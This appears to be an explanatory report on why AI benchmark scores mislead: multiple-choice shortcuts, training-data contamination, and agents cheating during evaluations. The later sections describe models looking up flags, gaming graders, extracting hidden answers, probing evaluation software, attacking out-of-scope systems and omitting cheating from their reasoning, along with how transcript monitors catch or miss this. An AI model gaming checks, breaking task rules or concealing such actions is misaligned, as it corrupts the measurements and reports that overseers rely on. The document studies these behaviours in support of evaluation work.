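The format can also change which model or safeguard looks best. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by nine points on the robust questions but scored the same on the fill-in version. O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, which retrains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on multiple choice, but slightly less on the fill-in version.

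### Crude cues or a reconstructed question?

Researchers disagree about what a high options-only score means. Chandak and colleagues regard it as a basic defect of multiple choice. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick answers from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gets 10%. It also reached 87% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag. The cleaning had lowered the options-only scores of models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned, but it left cues that a trained model could find. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can see the question may not use such cues.

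In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) studied how models manage without such training. With only the options and some worked examples, four open models beat the most-common-answer baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. To test for memorisation, the researchers supplied the question with four identical or blank options, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could answer. Almost no result beat the baseline. They then showed the options one at a time. On two of the three benchmarks, the models did worse than when they saw all four together, so they were probably comparing the options.

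The researchers then asked the models to guess the missing question and answer their own guess, which worked about as well as answering from the options directly. In 43 cases, Llama 2 70B chose the right option and wrote a question that one of the options answered. Its question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases, and never did when it chose the wrong option. Balepur and his co-authors concluded that models can sometimes reconstruct the question, but that this cannot explain all of their success.

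Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined the written reasoning of newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. GPT-5 got 55.7% of grade-school science questions right from the options alone. In the reasoning that the researchers read, models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, looked for patterns or guessed the question. On the science questions, a model's guess at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

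Some questions also contained cruder cues. One asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, explaining that it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. The researchers treat written reasoning as tentative evidence because it may not reflect how a model chose its answer. The reasoning did pass three standard checks, including one of whether models mentioned cues that the researchers had planted.

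Much of the disagreement is about what the score should show. A model that works out the question by recalling facts about the options has used knowledge of the subject, so its success is some evidence that a safeguard left that knowledge in place. But someone looking for dangerous information has no list of answers to choose from, so the model would have to produce the answer itself. Recognising the answer in a list is weaker evidence that it can do this, and choosing it because it is the longest option is evidence of neither the knowledge nor that ability.

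### Sorting the two kinds automatically

*BenchMarker*, by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that uses language models to audit multiple-choice tests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut if the majority answer is right but the guessed question differs in meaning from the original. GPT-5 was the best judge of whether two questions matched, and it agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

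On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the options-only score was 83%, but the tool reported shortcuts in only 6% of items. This may be an undercount. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work in which picking the odd option out was enough to score well on TruthfulQA. The models also guess the question after choosing an answer, so a correct guess doesn't prove that they used the question to choose. If the options make the topic obvious, a model could choose by a crude cue and still guess correctly.

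Removing the shortcut items from 12 benchmarks, which did not include WMDP, left the ranking of ten models unchanged. The models were also no more accurate on those items than on the rest, so they seem to have gained little from the cues when they could see the question. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but it doesn't show how the cues affect scores when a safeguard changes one model.

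Repairing a test can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong options written by a language model. The share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, by the tool's estimate. When the researchers asked three language models to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA, the models added a new error to between 56% and 68% of the questions.

### Asking for the answer itself

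Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. In their method, *answer matching*, the model writes its own answer, and a second model compares it with the correct one. On the maths problems, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with exact checking (0.97 on the scale above). On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, scores fell by more than 20 points without the options. The method cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

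Removing the options shrinks the test, because more than half of the questions in GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro were too vague without them or had several correct answers. The remaining questions were weighted more heavily towards science and mathematics, so the shorter test no longer covered the same mix of subjects. A model might also give a vague answer, or list several so that one matches, and Chandak and colleagues did not test how well the matching model handles such responses.

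Free-response tests are likely to be even harder to use for hazardous subjects. A model may refuse to write an answer that it would have picked from a list of choices, and an evaluator could mistake the refusal for ignorance. A correct written answer may also be too sensitive to publish, which would make the results harder for others to check.

Researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of having it write one. *RepSelect* (2026) does this for WMDP, but only on questions suited to its unlearning experiments. It keeps 189 of the biosecurity questions and uses 95 of them for the final measurement.

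*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) suggests deducting marks for wrong answers and letting the model abstain. With four options, deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer brings the expected score from blind guessing down to zero, but a model using a cue that picks the right answer half the time would still average a third of a point per question. The paper also suggests asking the model to explain its choice, which could expose a model that picked the right option for a bad reason. Someone has to judge the explanations, and for hazardous biology that probably means paying experts.

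## How does exposure in training inflate a score, and can it be detected?

Asking a model to write its own answer doesn't rule out a shortcut if the model remembers the answer from its training data. Developers train models on text from much of the public internet, which includes many tests and their solutions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a machine translation experiment in which contamination (test material in the training data) raised scores about 2.5 times as much for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. Exposure can therefore change which of two models looks better, even if both saw the same material.

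Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. They describe four ways information about an answer can reach a model through training, and a fifth, answer lookup, that happens during the test.

### Four ways for answers to enter the training data

In *direct* contamination, the training data contain the test item itself, even if reworded or translated. This often happens when someone publishes a benchmark and a developer's web crawler collects it. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the items private.

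*Derivative* contamination occurs when a model has been trained on the sources used to write a test. Suppose researchers build a private test in clinical genomics from published case reports. The model has never seen the questions, but it was trained on the reports and can recall which gene went with which symptoms. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, so evaluators have to check whether the sources were public, or write questions that require combining several of them. Cybersecurity tests have the same problem because test writers often start from public records of known vulnerabilities.

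*Temporal* contamination occurs when the training data include an outcome that the test asks the model to predict. Suppose a question presents the evidence available in 2015 and asks which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene in 2018, a model trained on text from 2020 can recall the discovery. Checking the question's sources doesn't reveal this, because they all date from before 2018. Evaluators need questions whose outcomes were still unknown when the training data ended.

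*Distributional* contamination occurs when an item is new but its pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the reasoning the evaluator wants to measure. Writing questions after the model's training cutoff doesn't prevent this. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a cryptography challenge on which OpenAI's o4-mini-high tried a well-known attack without checking that its conditions held. The same habit would succeed on any challenge where that attack happens to work. Angulo and colleagues recommend testing for this problem by choosing a set of changes in advance, such as new names, new numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting scores on both the original and the altered items.

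The paper concludes that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. This is true almost by definition, because the paper counts exposure as direct contamination if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. The claim's practical importance depends on how common the other three types are, which the paper does not measure.

Whether exposure counts as contamination depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that has read the virology literature has learned virology, and it should get credit for that on a test of virology knowledge. But if the test is supposed to show that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem from evidence, remembering the published answer is a shortcut.

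### Searching for the test

A developer can search its own training data for test items, usually by looking for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) did this when they trained models for cybersecurity. They converted all text to lower case and removed the punctuation. They then deleted any training sample that shared even one of the roughly 467,000 different 13-grams in their benchmarks.

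Small changes in wording can defeat such a filter. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one of them, James "writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week", and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The problem is 20 words long, so it contains eight runs of 13 consecutive words, all of which include "friends". If a website replaced "friends" with "cousins", the filter would keep the page, and a model could still learn the answer from it. Matching shorter runs would catch more copies but also more unrelated text, since phrases like "how many pages does he" are common.

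Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues tested the effect of rephrasing test items in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). Angulo and colleagues report that the rephrased items got past n-gram filters, and that training on them raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to the level of GPT-4's. The training on rephrased items was deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often they appear in ordinary training data.

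Ovadia and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their source documents before training on them, so an n-gram check on the rewritten text could easily have missed a document that a benchmark item came from. They therefore first removed the vulnerability records that appeared in two parts of one benchmark, and code linked to the test items of another. They also avoided generating multiple-choice questions, the format of most of their benchmarks. Together, their checks removed about 3.78% of the training samples.

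Their two models then scored 13.1 and 8.6 percentage points higher, on average, than the models they had started from. Some of that gain could still come from exposure. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot rule out leakage of paraphrased benchmark material into the training data. They also acknowledge that benchmarks and training data in this field often refer to the same public vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

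People without access to the training data can search the web instead. Wang and colleagues looked up each of AICrypto's 135 multiple-choice questions in a search engine and compared it with the top ten results. Only 12 questions had an overlap above 0.3 with the closest page, measured in runs of five words. But the researchers had taken the questions from university exams and practice websites and reworded them, so the low overlap confirms only that the wording changed. The models may still have seen the originals. AICrypto's experts also changed the numbers in calculation questions, which is a better precaution.

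### Testing the model for signs of memory

Evaluators can look for traces of the test in the trained model. A *canary string* is a random sequence of characters that test makers insert in their files. Developers can filter documents that contain it from the training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on one of those files. But someone who posts a single question on a forum is unlikely to copy the canary too, so a model that cannot complete the string may still have trained on the questions.

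*Membership inference* uses the probability a model assigns to a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. They also do this for simple or conventional text, so the evaluator has to know how probable the text would have been without exposure, which is hard to establish.

Comparing different orders of the same questions avoids this difficulty. Yonatan Oren and colleagues describe such a test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). If the order of the questions in a benchmark is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to assign its highest probability to the published order than to any other. Training on the file, however, may teach a model which question follows which. The evaluator joins the questions into one long text, records the probability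 that the model assigns to it, and repeats this for many random orders. If the model had not seen the file, the published order would be more probable than all of 99 random orders only one time in 100.

This is strong evidence, because the questions are the same in every order. However, the evaluator needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which many closed models don't provide. The method would also miss questions that the model saw one at a time or in a different order. It doesn't work if the test makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty. Even a clear positive result doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score.

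### New problems and altered problems

An evaluator can estimate the inflation by writing new items of the same difficulty and comparing scores on the old and new items. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that people wrote without help from language models.

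The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as those in GSM8K. Zhang and his co-authors matched the two sets on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

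Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K's test problems, with the most consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems. But the relationship was only moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so an evaluator who relied on probabilities alone would have misjudged some models.

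Even the models with large drops in accuracy could do some of the maths. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. A model whose accuracy doesn't drop may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and Zhang and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. They doubt that the company took special care to keep the test away from that model alone.

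Generating variations of existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers, keeping the solution steps the same. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the variations. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. In a separate test, adding a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

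Memorisation would explain the difference between changing names and changing numbers, because a remembered answer is still correct after a change of name. The difference would also appear if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the numbers in the variations tended to be larger. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, so a problem containing 5, 20 and 100 gets 0.7 + 1.3 + 2 = 4.

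They then retested 20 of the open models without treating 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent tests. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, and the larger numbers explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight, the effect was not significant with any of four other prompts.

The test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, because with only 100 original problems, a model that solves 80% of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points on that score alone. Długosz and colleagues also left out the variations with irrelevant statements. Their results undermine the sweeping claim about reasoning, but don't rule out that the models had memorised GSM8K.

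It is also unclear which type of contamination GSM-Symbolic detects. Angulo and colleagues cite it as an example of the distributional type, in which new problems follow a familiar pattern. But its templates came from problems that had been public since 2021, so a model could have learned the pattern or memorized the problems themselves. A model that did well on GSM1k but failed on altered versions of it would be a clearer example of distributional contamination.

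Studies of later models have had mixed results. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. The stronger models mostly handled new wording and formatting, and only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting material. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that altered versions of GSM8K still reduced accuracy in a group of models that included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5. Accuracy fell further as the meaning of the text changed more, even when the numbers and calculations stayed the same. That result pools all the models, so the weaker ones may account for much of the drop.

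*INDUCTION* (2026) tested whether models relied on familiar symbols in logic problems by replacing letters such as R with invented words such as "Blorp". With the invented words, GPT-5.2 solved 22 of 30 problems, up from 20, and Gemini 3 solved 10, down from 12. Neither score fell sharply, but 30 problems are too few to detect a modest effect, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

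### Do published solutions raise scores on hacking challenges?

In a capture-the-flag competition, players exploit a deliberately vulnerable program or cipher to find a secret string, the flag. Evaluators use challenges from past competitions to measure models' cybersecurity skills. Players often publish write-ups of their solutions, so models' training data may include them.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compared how three models performed on 180 published challenges from 2017 to 2023 and on new ones from five live competitions in 2025. Each model ran in two agent programs. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the published challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, and all six combinations did better on the published set. Ratings from a website that tracks competitions suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult. But the site rates whole competitions, not individual challenges,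 and the researchers acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) misreports the same paper by combining two separate experiments. It states that agents recalled flags from their training data 71 times and that mean success fell by 29% when these cases were excluded, which would be much stronger evidence if it were correct.

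The 71 cases come from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web search tool. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it found and used a write-up. The agent fetched these answers during the test, so the cases are not evidence of what the models had memorised.

The 29% comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues kept every case but told the models not to use "pre-trained knowledge or direct information" about the challenge. With this instruction, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each attempted 180 challenges, solved a total of 35 instead of 49. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the difference to models recalling or reconstructing known solutions. However, the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general security knowledge, which any human player would use. It is also unclear whether a model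 can ignore a solution it has memorised. The difference may also be due to chance, because two independent runs with the same true success rate would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

AICrypto's results seem to point the other way. Of its 150 cryptography capture-the-flag challenges, 85 have official solutions online and 65 don't. All 17 models did worse on the challenges with official solutions, going by the number solved. The table shows four of the models and the overall rates.

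| Model | 85 challenges with official solutions online | 65 challenges without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 68% |
| o3, high effort | 47% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 29% |
| All 17 models | 27% | 42% |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores. That conclusion is too strong. Seeing a solution in training should not make a challenge harder, so the two groups must differ in some other way, most likely because the challenges with official solutions are harder to begin with. If the models would have solved only 20% of those challenges without exposure, then contamination raised their success rate to 27%, and the table would show the same results.

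The two groups may also differ less in exposure than their labels suggest. Players have probably published write-ups for some of the challenges without an official solution. Also, 102 of the 150 challenges date from 2024 or 2025, so some official solutions may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

Wang and colleagues recorded the success rates of the top ten human participants on 100 of the challenges. Comparing only challenges that people found about equally hard would remove much of the difference in difficulty. Without such an adjustment, difficulty could have exaggerated the effect of contamination in CTFusion and hidden it in AICrypto, so neither result gives a usable estimate of that effect.

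### What can an outsider establish about a closed model?

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, and they usually cannot verify when the data end. Developers announce a cutoff date, but later stages of training may add newer text. Angulo and colleagues cite a study which found that reformatting alone can create or remove a drop in scores on questions written after the cutoff, so such a drop may not indicate contamination.

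An outsider can sometimes show that a model saw a test in training, for example when the model completes the test's canary string. But without the training data, an outsider can't prove that the model didn't see the test, which is why the disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an answer.

However, an outsider can test whether exposure affected the result by comparing the model's scores on the old items and on new ones of equal difficulty. If the model does as well on the new items, it matters little whether it had seen the old ones. If it does worse, the new score is the better estimate of its ability. Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones, but the changes must not make the items harder, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic may have done.

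Matching the difficulty is likely to be harder for a dangerous-capability evaluation than for GSM1k. Experts would have to write the new items, and other experts would have to attempt both sets. Language models that predate the test's publication would help little, because they might fail nearly every item in both sets if the test is very difficult.

Testing a closed model also exposes the new items, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers don't usually train on such data, but they kept a few problems back in case GSM1k leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so it could serve as a fresh test only for a limited time. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. An evaluator who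 wants to reuse a private test therefore needs the developer to agree not to store the items or train on them, and usually can't check whether the developer complies.

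## What if an agent finds the answer during the test?

Writing new test items after a model's training ends keeps the answers out of its training data, but an agent may still find them during the test. Suppose a hacking competition takes place in March, two months after a model's training ended. A player publishes a write-up in April, and an evaluator gives the model one of the challenges in May. The model can't have memorised the solution, but with internet access it can find the write-up and copy the flag, as agents did in the CTFusion study.

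Even without internet access, an agent can sometimes find the answer in the files it receives. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of published research. One task required GPT-5.4 to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The labels also appeared in the code of the plotting script, so the agent read them there and never ran the scripts.

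*Grader gaming* means making the scoring program award a pass without solving the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found examples of both answer lookup and grader gaming in its own tests. GPT-5 looked up an answer by downloading an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge, searching it for text in the format of a flag, and submitting the correct flag it found there. GPT-4o gamed the grader in a task that required it to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server hang. It never exploited the flaw, and instead sent the server random data until the server stopped responding. This passed because the scoring program checked only whether the server had gone down.

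### What did CAISI find in its logs?

In late 2025, CAISI searched the *transcripts* of its past evaluations for such cases. These records contain everything the agent wrote, every command it ran and every result it got back. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice.

CAISI had three language models review each transcript because there were too many for people to read. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the reviewers received a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what should and shouldn't count as cheating, and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence in a detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which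 cheating appeared to have produced a pass.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs where this led to a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Looked up flags or walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

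These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models, which hides large differences. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once. OpenAI's o3 made both lookups, a rate of 0.4%, and o4-mini committed all five cases of grader gaming, a rate of 1.0%. On Cybench, GPT-5 looked up the answer three times and o3 once, while at least nine other models never did so successfully. An evaluator deciding whether to trust a new model's score needs that model's rate, which could be far higher than the average.

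Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess Cybench flags without solving the challenge, some in most of their runs, but no guess was right. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring program restores those files before grading. The low success rates therefore partly reflect these benchmarks' protections, and the same behaviour could have produced many more false passes on a benchmark with weaker ones.

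Some of the agents had not broken any stated rule, because CAISI had never told them not to look up Cybench flags. CAISI's *Background* explains that such cases still count, because a solution that violates the evaluator's intent makes the measurement invalid, whatever the model understood. Such cases also make comparisons unfair to models that stick to the spirit of the task.

A more recent audit found much more lookup. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a language model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known fix. CAISI's figures are shares of all logs, not just successes, and Cursor's reviewer may have applied a broader definition, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap between 0.1% and 63%.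 CAISI's rates from 2025 are therefore not a reliable guide to how often newer models look up answers on other benchmarks.

### How much can lookup raise a score?

The number of lookups doesn't show how much they raised the score, because the agent might have solved some of those items anyway. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) provides enough data for a rough estimate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave questions from six medical benchmarks to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web repeatedly before it answers. A language model then checked whether the pages the agent had opened contained both the question and its answer.

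On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent opened a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Web search raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3%, and it was right more than 95% of the time when it had found the answer. Assuming it would have answered 72.5% of those 507 questions correctly without searching, finding the answers added at least 24% × (95 − 72.5), or about five points, roughly a third of the improvement. This estimate is too high if the questions with answers online were easier than the rest.

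On MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, search raised the score from 28.5% to 40.6%. A check found that the agent had looked up the answer to only 23 of 2,450 questions, which could explain at most about one of those 12 points unless the check missed many pages. Most of the improvement presumably came from legitimate research.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The largest effect was on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many subjects. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where the search results contained no links to likely sources of benchmark data (20.8%). But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions without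 such links were harder.

### How often do newer models try?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its cyber evaluations. In these evaluations, an agent has to find a flag by hacking a simulated system, under rules that limit what it may attack. AISI counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating if the agent uses it as a shortcut to the goal, but says the word doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

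AISI searched the transcripts with a language model and found that all five models tested had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

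These rates are again lower bounds, and they measure attempts to cheat, so they don't mean that cheating raised GPT-5.4's score by 14%. If AISI ran every model about 475 times, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. In that case, the three OpenAI models are too close to rank, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

AISI found no clear trend of more capable models cheating more or less often, though five models from two companies are too few to rule one out. It concluded that the details of a model's training substantially affect how often it cheats. Rogero reports that other studies disagree: Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models, while results on a benchmark called SpecBench showed the opposite. The differences between developers can be very large, which supports AISI's view that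 training matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the grader or took other forbidden shortcuts in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%.

A reviewer has to look at what the agent did, because asking the models was an unreliable way to detect cheating. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often unreliable too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

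AISI states that it manually reviews the transcripts of all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. "Successfully" here means without being caught, so AISI is claiming that its reviewers removed every case of cheating they found and know of no others. This is more assurance than most published scores offer, but it depends entirely on how good the reviewers are at detecting cheating.

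### How should evaluators score a compromised run?

Once reviewers find that an agent cheated in a run, they have to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed how much the scoring decision can matter when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests.

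METR sums up a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the model gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length. If *h* is the horizon and *k* is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, such a curve can take the form

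odds of success on a task of length *t* = (*h*/*t*)^*k*

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, or a 50% chance. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the compromised runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

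The range is so wide partly because few of the tasks are long. METR (2026) expanded its test suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. A handful of runs on those tasks can therefore have a large effect on the curve. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on one-hour tasks, and in 12 runs on 16-hour tasks it succeeds without cheating four times, fails three times and cheats five times.

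If cheating counts as success, the model passes 9 of the 12 long runs, so its odds of success are 3 at 16 hours and 9 at one hour. The formula gives *h*^*k* = 9 and (*h*/16)^*k* = 3. Dividing the first by the second gives 16^*k* = 3, so *k* is about 0.4 and *h* is 256 hours. If cheating counts as failure, the model passes 4 of 12, and the same calculation gives a horizon of about 8 hours. Discarding the five runs with cheating leaves 4 passes out of 7 and a horizon of about 24 hours. The three rules differ only in how they treat these five runs, but the largest estimate is about 30 times the smallest. It is also far longer than the longest task in the example, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

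Counting cheating as failure tends to underestimate models that cheat readily, because they probably could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The resulting score could still be too high, though, because any cheating that METR missed counts as a success.

Counting cheating as success assumes that the shortcut is as good as the ability. A model that read the expected answer in a hidden file would get credit for many hours of expert work, even though no such file would exist for a real project. (Whether lookup should count as a capability when the answer really is available to an attacker is a separate question.)

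Discarding the runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done about as well in them as it did in its other runs on tasks of similar length. If models are more likely to cheat when they are stuck, most of the discarded runs would have been failures, and the estimate would be too high. Discarding also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

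METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. The choice among them would have changed the conclusion, because, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be far ahead of both. METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but METR's time-horizon test contributed little to it, and cheating could have affected OpenAI's scores too.

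Evaluators can avoid choosing a rule by fixing the compromised tasks and running them again, but this adds time, and METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding compromised runs when they are rare and, when they are common, adding a check to the scoring system that marks them as failures. The GPT-5.6 Sol result suggests that neither rule is enough when cheating is concentrated in the few tasks that determine the score. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

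### What do transcript review and network isolation miss?

All of these scoring rules depend on finding the cheating first. Mohl and colleagues measured how well language models do this by comparing their verdicts with those of human graders. In detecting whether an agent had accessed answers, a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that people had confirmed and wrongly flagged 16% of the other transcripts. One based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. Counting a flag from either reviewer raised these rates to 75% and 20%.

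Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a lookup. The GPT-5.4 reviewer would find 35 of them and miss 15. It would also flag 152 of the 950 clean transcripts, so people would need to read 187 transcripts to confirm 35 cases. That is much less work than reading all 1,000, but the 15 missed lookups would still count toward the score. CAISI found that its reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. Mohl and colleagues say they did not try to maximize the performance of theirs.

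Reading a small sample is a poor way to find rare cheating. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation and a human reader catches 80% of violations, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one. The chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is then 0.96^75, or about 5%, so 75 clean transcripts are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5%. Mohl and colleagues recommend reading that many for this purpose. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, the figure CAISI found for Cybench, would take about 1,250 clean transcripts.

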